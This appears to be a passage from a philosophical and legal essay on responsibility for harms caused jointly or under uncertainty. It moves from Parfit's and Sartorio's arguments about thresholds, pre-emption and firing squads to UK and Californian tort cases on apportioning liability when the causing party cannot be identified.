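Tracing brings back the problem of luck. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who has not kept up with the medical journals and blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He does what he thinks best, so his fault is not having read the journals. Another doctor may neglect the same reading and never have to treat such a baby. Whether the first doctor is more to blame than the second is the same question as whether Reed is more to blame than Cole.

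Some avoidable ignorance is deliberate. Suppose Reed could have opened his rifle and looked, and would have held his fire if he had found live bullets. Looking would then have had a one in ten chance of saving the prisoner. If he refused to look so that he could later tell himself he didn't know, he took no greater risk than a marksman who had no chance to look. But his attitude seems worse, because he chose to spare himself guilt rather than try to protect the prisoner. Criminal law has a doctrine of *wilful blindness* for such people. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that something is true generally counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. One in ten is not a high probability, so Reed would not count as knowing that he had the live bullets. The Utah shooters might count as knowing, because each had a four in five chance of having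 a live round.

The sixty actors did not choose their ignorance of the threshold and could not have avoided it, but it does not excuse them, just as Reed's ignorance does not excuse him.

### When nobody can ever find out

If the prison melts down the rifles, nobody can ever discover who killed the prisoner, but there is still a fact about who did. In other cases there may be no such fact. Bernstein, in *Causal and Moral Indeterminacy*, describes an officer, Jane, who sees four enemies about to kill four of her soldiers. She has one bullet and could save any one of the soldiers, but she cannot bring herself to choose, and all four soldiers die. Bernstein argues that Jane's failure caused one death but that it is indeterminate which, so even someone who knew everything about the battle could not say whom she would have saved.

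Bernstein thinks it can be indeterminate in the same way who caused a harm. In her example, any one of fifty doctors could save a patient by pressing a button, but none of them does. In her view, there is no fact about which doctor caused the death. This example is less convincing, because the patient would have lived if any of the doctors had pressed the button, so we can say that all fifty caused the death. Bernstein replies that they could not all have saved him, but that is a problem only if the death has to be divided among them.

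In the sixty-actor case with a threshold of 30, if people act one after another, the thirtieth act is the trigger, even if nobody recorded whose it was. If they all act at the same instant, no act is the thirtieth, so there is no fact about which one was the trigger. In both situations, no act was pivotal, because the other 59 would have been enough to cause the harm.

If outcomes add to blame, one of the ten marksmen deserves more blame than the others, and nobody can know which. Blaming all ten as killers would be unjust to nine of them, and blaming each a tenth as much as a killer would be wrong about every one, since nine killed nobody and all ten deserve blame for firing. If Zimmerman is right, the loss of the rifles matters much less, because all ten deserve the same degree of blame and the only thing we cannot know is which of them is also to blame for the death.

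Bernstein holds that where there is no fact about causation, moral responsibility is indeterminate too. She objects that blaming Jane for failing to act, whatever the failure caused, ignores what the soldiers' families care about. If the enemy had been armed only with rubber bands, the same failure would not have mattered. But Jane knew the enemy had guns, which is enough to explain the difference. We can blame her for doing nothing when she knew she could save a life, without deciding whose life it was. It would be more useful to find out whether she froze from panic or indifference than to settle that question.

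Guilt also depends on whether there is a fact about who triggered the harm. All ten marksmen can feel guilty for firing, but guilt for killing the prisoner fits only one of them, and each knows that he is probably not the one. None of them can feel agent-regret for the killing quite as the lorry driver does, because none knows that he did it. Each can still reasonably be troubled by the thought that he may have. If sixty people act at once and the threshold is 30, there is no fact about which of them triggered the harm, so none has reason to agonise over whether they did, though they can all feel guilty for taking part.

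A marksman who apologized to the prisoner's family by saying "I killed him" would probably be saying something false. Each of the ten marksmen could truthfully say that he fired at the prisoner knowing he might have the live bullets. Jane can tell all four families together that one of the soldiers would have lived if she had fired, but she cannot tell any one family that it would have been their son.

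## Responsibility for harms that others also cause or would have caused

Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot was pivotal, because he would have died without it. If only pivotal acts make people responsible for a harm, then neither shooter is responsible for his death, which few people would accept. Either responsibility does not require a pivotal act, or the shooters are to blame for something other than the death.

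### Harming people together

Parfit (1984), in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, rejects the assumption that only an act's own effects can make it wrong. He uses "harm" to mean leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, so he agrees that neither shooter harms the man. But he argues that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

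This principle needs a rule about who belongs to the group. The man would also have lived if both shooters and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire had no part in his death. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

In threshold cases there is often no single smallest group whose restraint would have prevented the harm. If 60 people act and the threshold is 30, any 31 of them could have prevented it by refraining. Parfit recognises the same difficulty in a rescue where five people take part when four would be enough, and he handles such cases by asking what each person had reason to believe. Someone who brings a pint of water for thirsty men, and finds the water cart already full, has no moral reason to pour it in. He states this rule only for benefits. If it also held for harms, a shooter who knew that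 another bullet was coming would have no moral reason not to shoot, which is what the group principle was meant to deny.

In Parfit's best-known example, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the current to each of a thousand victims. The victims end up in severe pain, though none of them could notice the effect of any one button. Parfit offers two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. The first is that each torturer's act is one of a set of acts that together cause severe pain. The second is that pain can get worse by amounts too small to notice, so the tiny amounts each torturer adds to the pain of a thousand people total as much suffering as severely torturing one person.

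Parfit prefers to appeal to the effects of single acts because of a further case. One morning only one torturer comes to work, but natural causes have already put the victims in as much pain as five hundred button presses would have. Pressing the button then has the same effect as on a day when five hundred colleagues have already pressed theirs. Parfit thinks the lone torturer acts wrongly, and asks how it could matter whether the rest of the harm comes from other people or from nature.

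The version of the group principle that Parfit applies to the torturers covers people who believe that enough others will act to cause the suffering. The sixty actors know that all the others will act, but they think there is only a 0.60 chance that sixty acts are enough. He does not specify how confident people must be in this belief. If 0.60 is enough, each of the sixty does wrong by joining a group that will probably cause the harm, even though each has only a 0.01 chance of being pivotal.

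Parfit changed his mind four years later in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), where he says that the mistake was his own and that we never need to appeal to what groups do together. He distinguishes acts that are wrong given all the facts from acts that are wrong given what the actor had reason to believe, and ties blame to the actor's beliefs. If neither shooter knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was killing a man who would otherwise have lived. Without deciding who caused the death, we can say that both attempted murder, and Parfit thinks it would not be unjust to punish each as much as a successful murderer.

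The shooters' wrongdoing is harder to explain if each was certain that the other would fire. Parfit says we then have to ask why they fired. If they had agreed beforehand to fire, each did wrong by agreeing, because at that stage the agreement made the death more likely. If they fired under orders, or to shield each other from responsibility for the killing, their motives may deserve blame. But if people have harmless motives and are certain that their acts will change nothing, he has no reason to condemn them.

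Uncertainty makes this later view much more demanding. Parfit holds that if there is any chance that enough others will refrain, and refraining cannot make things worse, each person ought to refrain. For the sixty actors, this is the same as Kagan's argument from expected harm. Each does wrong by adding a 0.01 chance of the harm, and belonging to a group makes no difference.

Other philosophers have kept the group principle. Eggleston objects that the principle commits Parfit to the view that merely taking part in something matters morally, even when doing so achieves nothing. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* replies that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, without participation having any special importance.

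### Dividing the harm equally

When n people cause a harm together, one way to divide responsibility is to hold each of them responsible for 1/n of the harm. Kagan calls this a method of "bookkeeping" and raises two objections to it.

One problem with crediting each contributor with an equal share of the result is that it gives bad advice. Suppose five people save 25 lives, although four of them could have done it. Each person's share is five lives, so on this method each does better by joining in than by going elsewhere to save one person who will otherwise die. This is clearly wrong, because the fifth rescuer adds nothing. Equal shares can also lead people to leave when they should stay. Parfit imagines a rescue that will save a hundred people only if all four available rescuers take part, while one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. That rescuer's share of the joint rescue is only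 25 lives, so the method favors leaving, even though the hundred people would then die.

Parfit shows how to repair the method. We start with a person's own share, subtract any loss that their joining causes to the other members' shares, and add any gain. The fourth rescuer then has a share of 25 lives, plus the 75 that the other three could not have saved alone, which makes 100. But the same is true of all four rescuers, so the "shares" add up to 400 lives. Each one measures the difference that the person made, not a portion of the lives saved.

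Kagan also objects that a person's share of a harm does not show whether that person's act changed anything. Someone who judges acts by their results therefore cannot use shares to condemn an act.

Both objections concern how people should decide what to do, so they don't rule out equal division as a way of assigning blame afterwards. Each of the sixty would be responsible for H/60 if the harm occurred and for nothing if it did not. Before acting, each would expect a share of 0.01H, which equals the expected harm of the act. If everyone knew that the threshold was 30, each person's share would still be H/60, but the expected harm of each act would be zero. Equal division therefore avoids the conclusion that nobody is responsible for a disaster that sixty people caused. But it also reduces each person's responsibility whenever another person joins in, and it's hard to see why a murderer should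 be less responsible because he brought an accomplice.

### Taking part and contributing

Kutz, a philosopher of law, thinks that people can be accountable for a whole harm without making any difference to it. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* quotes his principle that people who intentionally take part in a harm are accountable for what they do together "independently of the actual difference I make". For example, an airman who took part in the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War might truthfully say that he had no effect on how many civilians died. Something would be wrong with him if he therefore didn't care what had happened. He still has a moral connection to the firestorm that a person at home in Iowa does not, and that connection calls for regret and self-scrutiny, and perhaps for active support for peace with Germany after the war.

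*Complicity* bases this accountability on people's intention to take part in a group effort. All ten marksmen intended to take part in an execution, so all ten are accountable for the prisoner's death, including the nine who fired blanks. Having only a one in ten chance of firing the live round does not reduce any marksman's accountability.

The sixty actors are a less clear case. If they are carrying out a plan together, each is accountable for the whole harm if it occurs, whatever the threshold was. If they are villagers who each want an extra fish for dinner, they have no common project, and an account based on intentions to join one does not obviously apply. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, finds the principle an attractive starting point but argues that it needs expanding. The political theorist Robert Goodin requires less for responsibility. He holds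 people responsible for voluntarily and knowingly being part of a collective activity, even if they did not causally contribute to its outcome, as Torpman (2024) reports in *Responsibility-Based Reasons to Act in Collective Impact Cases*. Villagers who know that they are helping to overfish the lake might well be responsible on this view.

Another approach keeps the link between responsibility and causing harm, but uses a looser test of causation. As Torpman states it, an act contributes to an outcome if it belongs to a set of acts that was enough to bring the outcome about, and no smaller set within that set would have been enough. Philosophers and lawyers call this the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Suppose five people push a car that takes four people to move. Any four of them form such a set, and each person belongs to four of these sets. All five therefore contributed,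 even though the car would still have moved if any one of them had not pushed.

When sixty people act and the threshold is thirty, any thirty acts form a set of this kind, so each person contributes to the harm. They can never find out whether they were pivotal, but if the harm occurs, each can be certain of having contributed to it. Beforehand, each person has a 0.60 chance of contributing if they act and no chance if they refrain. The chance of being pivotal is sixty times smaller, at 0.01.

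The test gives a different result for the marksmen. The live round was enough to kill the prisoner by itself, and a blank is not necessary to any set of shots that would kill him. Only one marksman therefore contributed to the death, and each had a one in ten chance of being that man. The simple form of the test also ignores timing. If the lake's fish stock collapses when the thirtieth fish is taken, people who fish afterwards cannot have caused the collapse, yet their acts could still belong to a set of thirty that would be enough to cause it. The test must therefore count only sets of acts that took place before the harm.

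In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and Van Hees make the test part of an account of responsibility for outcomes. A person must have chosen the act freely, the act must have contributed to the outcome, and the person must have had "avoidance potential", which makes it reasonable to demand that they should have acted otherwise. None of the sixty could have prevented the harm if the threshold was 30, but each could have avoided contributing to it. The account is therefore much stricter than Naumov and Tao's, which holds people responsible only if they knew how to guarantee a different outcome. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, reads Braham and Van Hees as holding that, in principle, everyone who contributes to a collective harm is blameworthy.

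Hindriks thinks views of this kind ask too much when they tell people to do their part even with no chance of success. In his view, people have to do their part in preventing a harm only if the chance of success is high enough, and how high it has to be depends on what is at stake. If a search of a shopping centre has failed, people may stop looking for a lost teddy bear but must go on looking for a lost child, even if the chance of success is the same. The sixty actors might therefore have to refrain for a one in a hundred chance of preventing a death, but not for the same chance of preventing a muddy lawn.

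### Responsibility without causation

Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, argues that people can be responsible for a harm that their own conduct did not help cause. She imagines a leak at a chemical plant that will cause an explosion unless two workers in separate rooms each press a button at the same moment. With no time to talk, each independently decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. In a second version, a machine is supposed to press one of the buttons, but that button jams. The only worker again keeps reading, and the plant explodes.

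Her argument has four steps:

1. When there are two workers, each is responsible for the explosion. Otherwise each worker's neglect would excuse the other's, although the plant exploded only because both neglected their duty.
2. When the other button jams, the worker's failure to press does not cause the explosion, because pressing would have achieved nothing. In the same way, a person who does not bother to swim out to a drowning child has not caused the child's death if sharks would have stopped any rescue.
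3. Whether a person or a machine is in charge of the other button cannot affect what the first worker's failure causes.
4. So when there are two workers, neither one's failure causes the explosion, although both workers are responsible for it.

According to Sartorio, the cause of the explosion is the fact that nobody pressed the two buttons together. Both workers are responsible for that fact, and therefore for the explosion. When the second button jams, the same fact causes the explosion, but the worker is not responsible for that fact because a machine was at fault.

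Defenders of the sufficient-set test would reject the second step, because one unpressed button is enough for an explosion. Sartorio replies that if we count failures like this as causes, we will probably have to count almost any omission as a cause of almost anything that follows it.

Sartorio extends the idea to elections. In her example, a bad candidate gets 30 votes and a good one gets 20, while 50 supporters of the good candidate stay at home. The good candidate lost because 11 more supporters were needed and did not turn out, not because of any single abstention, and each of the 50 may share responsibility for that. If the reasoning also applies to acts, as she believes it sometimes does, then each of the 60 actors is at least partly responsible for the harm when the threshold is 30, because the harm happened as a result of at least 30 people acting. She does not say how to divide the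 responsibility.

On this view, knowing only the odds could still affect a person's responsibility. Sartorio suggests that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee that something they are responsible for would probably cause it. A 0.60 chance meets that condition. If the threshold could be any number up to 10,000, sixty acts would create a chance of only 0.006, so under this condition no one would be responsible for the harm even if it occurred. A marksman who fires a blank may also not be responsible for the death. In Sartorio's example, someone fires at an enemy and misses just as a sniper kills the man. She holds the person who missed responsible only for trying to kill him.

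The weakest part of Sartorio's argument is the contrast between a person and a machine. Parfit thought it could not matter whether one adds to a harm alongside other people or alongside nature. Sartorio explicitly disagrees, but says that explaining why a jammed button excuses the worker would require a deeper study of moral luck. The worker is equally negligent in both versions, and she allows that someone who rejects moral luck could hold the worker responsible in both.

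### Harms with no sharp threshold

The sixty-actor case has an exact threshold that nobody can see, but some harms may not have one. Kagan thinks that even the torturers' victims have thresholds. A victim will say that he is not in pain when all the switches are off and that he is when all of them are on, so his answer must change between two neighbouring settings. Kagan infers that those two settings feel different to the victim. Each torturer then has a chance of flipping the switch that makes this difference, and the argument from expected harm applies.

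Hedden reports several objections to this from Nefsky. Damaged tissue might change the victim's answer without changing how he feels. Even if two settings feel different, it doesn't follow that one feels worse. Nefsky also gives an example that doesn't involve feelings, in which two poor communities have an equal claim to a supply of water. Giving one of them a few more drops doesn't make the division less fair, but giving it enough drops would.

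Hedden concedes that Kagan's argument from the victim's answers is weak, and offers another. If each setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, which it obviously is not. So at least one switch must change how painful the machine is, whether or not the victim can tell. Likewise, at least one drop must change how fair the division is.

However, two outcomes can differ in value without either being better. Hedden compares a job in philosophy with a job in journalism, where perhaps neither is better. If they were equally good, adding $100 to the philosophy job would make it better than the journalism job, but it might not. Philosophers call such options *on a par*. In Hedden's revised torture case, each switch makes the pain slightly stronger but also changes it from throbbing to burning, or from burning back to throbbing. Suppose that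 a slightly stronger pain of one kind is on a par with a slightly weaker pain of the other. Then no switch makes the outcome worse, and everyone can be certain of this about their own act, even though having every switch on is far worse than having them all off.

Hedden shows that uncertainty about what other people will do can still make it wrong to flip a switch. Suppose sixty people each have a switch, and one of them thinks the number of others who will flip theirs is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 59. The total is then equally likely to be any number from 1 to 60 if this person flips, and any number from 0 to 59 if not. Totals from 1 to 59 have the same probability either way, so the only difference is that flipping carries a 1/60 chance that all sixty switches are on, while not flipping carries a 1/60 chance that none is. Since sixty is much worse than none, the person should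 not flip.

This depends on a principle about choices between options that are on a par, and Hedden notes that a rival principle permits flipping. Even on the principle he uses, someone who knew exactly how many others would flip would be permitted to flip too. So if each of the sixty knew that the other 59 would flip, all sixty would be permitted to. It is odd that they would be permitted to flip precisely when they were certain of causing terrible pain together.

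Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, avoids this result by changing what counts as making a difference. In one of his examples, people will ruin a lawn if enough of them take a short cut across it, though no single crossing seems to. He argues that each crossing makes the damage more *secure*, meaning roughly that more would have to change to prevent it. An act that does this is one of the causes of the harm, even if the harm would have happened anyway.

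With a threshold of 30, preventing the harm would have required 31 of the sixty actors to refrain. If only 59 had acted, 30 of them would have had to refrain. Each act therefore makes the harm more secure, because one more person would have to refrain to prevent it. If the threshold is 85, each act instead brings the harm one step closer. People who know only the odds can thus be sure that their acts count against them, wherever the threshold is. Gunnemyr holds that people are to blame for the outcome itself exactly when their own poor quality of will toward it was one of its causes. A villager who took an extra fish without caring what happened to the lake could therefore be to blame for its collapse.

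The account works only if we specify which possibilities to consider, a range Gunnemyr calls the "possibility horizon". It has to include some possibilities in which the harm happens and some in which it does not. One more fish makes a difference if we treat the neighbours' choices as open, but not if we treat their overfishing as settled, because then the lake is doomed in every possibility. Gunnemyr thinks this explains why people have conflicting intuitions about such cases, and that the view that they have a reason to hold back is often the more correct one. But people who want the extra fish will tend to prefer the narrower horizon, which treats the overfishing as settled.

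A recent paper, *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, applies the account to harms where there may be no fact about whether the total so far is harmful, or whether one more act played any causal part. Bernstein concluded that responsibility is indeterminate when causation is. *Difference‐Making* argues that people still have a moral reason not to make a harm more secure, even if their acts don't settle the outcome or straightforwardly affect its probability. Other considerations can outweigh this reason.

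It is not obvious why making a harm more secure should matter morally if the act makes the harm neither worse nor more likely. Trampling a lawn that a thousand people have already ruined makes the ruin more secure, but it gives the gardener little to complain about. The problem is less serious when people are unsure of the threshold, because an act that makes the harm more secure will then usually make it slightly more likely too, as each of the sixty acts does.

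### The excuse that someone else would have done it

The two shooters both fired, but often only one person acts, and that person claims that somebody else would have done the same thing. The chemist George could say this about the weapons job. To judge this excuse, we have to distinguish between causing a harm, affecting whether it occurs, and making it occur sooner.

In cases of pre-emption, a person can cause a death without making a difference to whether it happens. In one of Parfit's examples, someone tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Before it takes effect, a second person kills him painlessly. The second person caused the death and made it happen a few minutes sooner, but made no difference to whether the man died that day. Parfit thinks the second person did not harm the man, because escaping a painful death was worth more to him than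 the lost minutes. Parfit condemns the killing only because the killer intentionally joined the poisoner in a group that together harmed the man.

Parfit then changes the killer's motive. The second person now knows about the poison, and can save somebody else's life only by an act that will also kill the poisoned man at once. Parfit thinks this person should do it, and calls the poisoner "the real murderer", although the poison killed nobody. If he is right, causing a death is neither enough to make an act wrong nor necessary for responsibility.

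An act can also cause a death without making it happen sooner. Suppose one person poisons a desert traveller's water bottle and another punctures it, so that the traveller dies of thirst instead. Parfit denies that causing the traveller to die of thirst is enough to make the second person a killer. If it were, every doctor who saved a patient would be a killer too, because the patient would eventually die at a different time and in a different way.

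Making an inevitable harm happen sooner can be a serious wrong. Every murder victim would have died eventually, but the murderer takes the time the victim would otherwise have had.

Suppose a company pumps so much water from a reservoir that salt water gets in and permanently ruins it. If the company had held back, a rival would certainly have ruined the reservoir a year later. If nobody had overpumped, it would have lasted another thirty years, and each year of water is worth $1 million to the local town. The company caused the ruin. The reservoir would have been ruined anyway, but the company made it happen a year earlier, which cost the town $1 million. The town is $30 million worse off than if nobody had overpumped.

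The best argument for the excuse is that we already accept the same reasoning about benefits. Parfit imagines someone who can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and who knows that somebody else will save the life if they do not. They should save the arm, and it would be foolish to save the life to take credit for it. It seems inconsistent to ignore benefits that would have happened anyway but count such harms. The company might also have had a good reason to pump early. If the water kept a hospital open during a drought, that could justify a $1 million loss, and it would be a mistake not to pump because the loss looked like $30 million.

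The best argument against this view is that it leaves nobody responsible for the other $29 million. The company would be responsible only for the year that it took, and the rival never pumped any water. Yet the reservoir failed entirely because of what one company did and what another was ready to do. Parfit's original group principle does not easily fill this gap, since it concerns sets of acts, and the rival did not act. The sufficient-set test does better. It implies that the company caused the whole loss, because the company's pumping was enough to ruin the reservoir and the rival's plans contributed nothing. Sartorio's point about the two workers also applies, since one party's willingness to do wrong is a poor reason to excuse another party for doing it.

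These arguments are partly about different things. The rival's plans affect how much damage the company's decision adds, and so whether the decision was justified, but the company still ruined the reservoir. A company that pumped to save a hospital, knowing that the town would lose only a year of water, may have done nothing wrong. A company that pumped for a small profit willingly destroyed the town's water supply and is answerable for that, even though its decision deprived the town of only one extra year of water.

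Even a little doubt about whether the rival will act also greatly weakens the excuse. Suppose the company is 90 per cent sure that the rival will act, leaving a 10 per cent chance that the reservoir would last the full thirty years if the company did not pump. The expected loss from pumping is then 0.9 × $1 million + 0.1 × $30 million, or $3.9 million, nearly four times as much as if the rival were certain to act. Unless the company is more than about 97 per cent sure, most of the expected loss comes from the chance that nobody else would have ruined the reservoir.

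For the sixty actors, the possibility of being replaced lowers the pivot probability. If anyone who refrained had an 80 per cent chance of being replaced by a newcomer, refraining would reduce the number of acts only one time in five, so the pivot probability would fall from 0.01 to 0.002. If replacement were certain, it would be zero. Each person who acted would still have a 0.60 chance of contributing to the harm under the sufficient-set test, because that test depends on who actually acted.

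People who offer this excuse usually treat their replacement's behaviour as fixed. Hindriks agrees that what others are disposed to do can affect a person's obligations, but he argues that when too few people are willing to help, a person may have a duty to persuade more people to do so. The company may be right that holding back alone would give the town only one more year of water. But if its rival held back too, the town would have water for thirty years, so the company also has to say whether it ever asked the rival to stop.

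## Who must pay when the cause cannot be identified

A town that has lost its reservoir will want compensation, whatever philosophers conclude about blame. If the town knows which company ruined the reservoir, it knows whom to sue. Courts have had more trouble when any of several careless parties may have caused the loss and nobody can find out which one did.

### The but-for rule

Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the harm would not have happened *but for* the defendant's carelessness. The claimant only has to show that this is more likely than not.

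A claimant who shows a 51 per cent chance therefore recovers the whole loss, while one who shows 49 per cent recovers nothing. As the UK Supreme Court acknowledged in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), some defendants pay for harm they did not cause and others do not pay for harm they did cause. The rule at least favours the more likely explanation when there is a single suspect, but with several suspects it can lead to a result that everyone knows is wrong. If two people were careless and each has a 50 per cent chance of having caused the injury, neither has to pay, although one of them certainly caused it. If the prisoner's family sued the ten marksmen, none would be liable, since each has only a one in ten chance of having killed him. Nor would any of the sixty actors be liable, because even after the harm each has only a 1/60 chance of having been pivotal.

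### Two hunters

In November 1945, Charles Summers went quail shooting in California with two other men, Tice and Simonson. A quail flew up between them, and both men fired towards Summers from 75 yards away, though they could see him. One pellet hit his eye and another his lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, and the pellet that caused it could have come from only one gun.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California held both hunters liable. Both had been negligent, and both would have escaped liability if Summers had to prove whose pellet hit him. The court therefore shifted the burden of proof to the two men, leaving "each to absolve himself if he can". Neither could, so they were subject to *joint and several liability*, which means the victim can collect the full amount from either wrongdoer, but only once, and the wrongdoers settle the shares between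 themselves.

The judges added that defendants are usually better placed to know who caused an injury, but the same court later conceded that this was hardly true of two men firing at about the same time. A better reason is that if somebody has to bear the cost of a mistake, it should be someone who was careless.

A rule that shifts the burden of proof to the defendants is harder to apply to three hunters than to two, because each could point out that there was a two in three chance he did not cause the injury. If those odds were enough to clear him, all three would escape liability and the victim would get nothing. The rule helps the victim only if defendants must produce evidence about the event itself, such as proof that one of them was using a different size of shot.

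### Paying by market share

Between 1941 and 1971, drug companies sold DES, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell, whose mother took it, later developed a tumour and blamed the drug, but by then nobody could tell which company had made the DES her mother took. About 200 companies had made it, all to the same formula, and only five were parties to the appeal in her lawsuit.

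In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California declined to apply the hunters' rule as it stood, because the company that made the DES that injured Sindell might not be in court, whereas whoever shot Summers certainly was. The judges also refused to treat the companies as partners in a common plan, because firms in any industry copy one another's methods. Instead, they held by four votes to three that Sindell could sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would owe damages in proportion to its share of the market, unless it proved that it did not make the drug that injured her. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after she was born.

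Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even though it very probably did not cause the claimant's injury. This is true of every company with a small market share. The majority answered that each company would pay for roughly the harm its own product had done. Suppose DES injured 1,000 women with equal losses, and one company made a fifth of the supply. Its pills probably injured about 200 of the women, and paying a fifth of every woman's loss costs the same as paying those 200 in full. Under the but-for rule, this company would pay nobody, while a company with 60 per cent of the market might have to pay all 1,000 in full.

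Under market-share liability, a defendant pays the wrong amount in nearly every individual case but about the right amount in total. That is a good defence of the rule when there are many victims, but a weaker one when a harm happens only once, because there are no other cases to offset the error.

### From contributing to a harm to adding to its risk

British judges developed their rules mainly in cases about industrial disease. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steel worker developed pneumoconiosis, a lung disease that gets worse as dust builds up, after breathing silica dust from a pneumatic hammer and from grinding machines. His employer was at fault only for the dust from the grinders, since nobody knew a practicable way to remove the hammer's dust. According to the Court of Appeal's *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks Ltd & Ors* (2016), Lord Reid thought it a mistake to ask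 which source had probably caused the disease, because the dust from both had caused it. It was enough that the grinders had made a *material contribution*, one that was more than negligible. The employer had to pay for the whole disease, but it had not argued for paying less. In later cases of this kind, judges have divided the damages according to each defendant's share.

This rule requires proof that the defendant's dust did some of the damage, but in *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972) a worker won without that proof. The Board provided no showers at its brick kilns, so he had to cycle home caked in dust, and he developed dermatitis. Doctors could say that the ride home had increased his risk, but not that it had contributed to the disease.

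The same difficulty arose with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos. Inhaling more asbestos makes the disease more likely but no more severe, and a single fibre may be enough to start it. One victim, Mr Matthews, had breathed asbestos dust while working for three firms, one of which employed him for only five or six weeks. He could not show whose asbestos had made him ill. The Court of Appeal dismissed his claim and two others. *House of Lords asbestos judgment marks significant development*, by the law firm CMS, quotes the court's refusal to compensate people who were "quite unable to prove who was the culprit".

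The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed this in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd* (2002). An employer that had wrongfully and materially increased a worker's risk of mesothelioma was liable if the worker developed it, even if nobody could prove that its asbestos caused the disease. Lord Bingham accepted that this might be unjust to an employer that had done no harm, but thought it a greater injustice to leave victims without compensation. He pointed out that without this rule, an employer could avoid liability by hiring only people who had already inhaled large amounts of asbestos elsewhere.

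The judges did not extend this rule to every uncertain cause. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a baby went blind after a doctor negligently let him have too much oxygen, but four other conditions might equally have caused the blindness, and the claim failed. Lord Hoffmann at first saw no principled difference between this case and the asbestos cases. He later decided that he had been wrong and that the rule applies only if all the possible causes work in the same way. This requirement makes some sense, because a man with mesothelioma has certainly suffered the harm that made the asbestos dangerous, while the baby may not have suffered the harm that made the oxygen dangerous. Yet the chance that the defendant caused the harm could be 20 per cent in both cases, and only the man with mesothelioma would receive compensation.

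### Dividing the bill by risk

*Fairchild* left open how much each employer owed. Mr Barker died of mesothelioma after working with asbestos for six weeks at one firm, for about six months at another, and for several short periods as a self-employed plasterer. The first firm was insolvent, so the lower courts made the second firm pay the full damages, less 20 per cent for Barker's failure to protect himself.

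In the House of Lords' *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), a majority decided that the second firm owed only a share proportionate to the risk it had created. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if an employer is liable for creating a risk, the risk is the damage it has done. Unlike the disease, a risk can be divided, just as someone who buys a whole book of raffle tickets has a larger share of the chances than someone who buys one. He drew support from the DES cases, in which courts in California and New York had by then held that each company owed only its own share, even if others could not pay (*several liability*). Hoffmann agreed that a person who has caused a harm should not pay less because somebody else caused it too, but he thought this did not apply to a person who only might have caused it.

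The decision was costly for victims whose former employers had gone out of business. In a case the judges heard alongside Barker's, insolvent firms accounted for 83 per cent of the time Mr Patterson had worked with asbestos, so his family could expect to recover only about a sixth of the damages. Parliament responded the same year with section 3 of the *Compensation Act 2006*, which makes every responsible employer liable for all the damage from mesothelioma. An employer that pays can recover contributions from the others, normally in proportion to how long each exposed the victim.

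An employer may now owe full damages even if there is only a small probability that it caused the harm. According to the UK Supreme Court, Enid Costello's work exposed her to only 18 per cent more asbestos than she would have breathed from the general atmosphere. If the risk rises in proportion to the dose, the chance that her employer's asbestos caused her mesothelioma was 18/118, or about 15 per cent. The Court of Appeal had nevertheless held the employer liable for causing the disease.

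The Act does not cover other diseases. James Heneghan died of lung cancer, and the six former employers in the case accounted for 35.2 per cent of the asbestos he had breathed. His son argued that every employer's asbestos had contributed to the cancer, as the grinders' dust had contributed to the steel worker's disease. The Court of Appeal disagreed and applied *Barker*, so the family received £61,600 instead of £175,000. In a House of Commons debate in March 2026, recorded in Hansard as *Asbestos-related Lung Cancer* (2026), Douglas McAllister MP called for Parliament to extend the Act to lung cancer. The minister replied that the government had no immediate plans to review the law, but agreed to meet him.

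Heneghan's case depended partly on whether his disease had a threshold. In *Sienkiewicz*, Lord Phillips had described lung cancer from smoking as a disease that begins once the cumulative dose passes a threshold. If asbestos works the same way, every employer's asbestos helped the total dose reach the threshold, as each of the sixty acts does, and the son's argument looks strong. The trial judge thought instead that a larger dose only makes the cancer more likely, so some employers' asbestos may have played no part.

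### Three firms and one loss

Suppose three firms each carelessly release the same chemical, and one of the releases causes a loss of £900,000. Nobody can tell whose release caused the loss, but the chances that it was the first, second or third firm's are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The table shows what each firm would owe under each rule. "Up to £900,000" means that the victim can demand the full amount from any firm but cannot collect more than £900,000 in total.

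| Rule | 50% firm | 30% firm | 20% firm | Victim receives if the 50% firm is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for rule | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| *Summers* | up to £900,000 | up to £900,000 | up to £900,000 | £900,000 |
| *Sindell*, several liability | £450,000 | £270,000 | £180,000 | £450,000 |
| *Bonnington*, with later division of damages | £450,000 | £270,000 | £180,000 | £450,000 |
| *Fairchild*, if liability is joint | up to £900,000 | up to £900,000 | up to £900,000 | £900,000 |
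| *Barker* | £450,000 | £270,000 | £180,000 | £450,000 |
| *Compensation Act 2006* | up to £900,000 | up to £900,000 | up to £900,000 | £900,000 |

Only the but-for rule applies to the three firms without change. The first firm escapes liability because causation must be more likely than not, and 50 per cent falls just short. At 51 per cent it would owe the full £900,000. The trial judge in Heneghan suggested that an employer responsible for 56 per cent of the asbestos could be liable on this basis, but the Court of Appeal left the point undecided.

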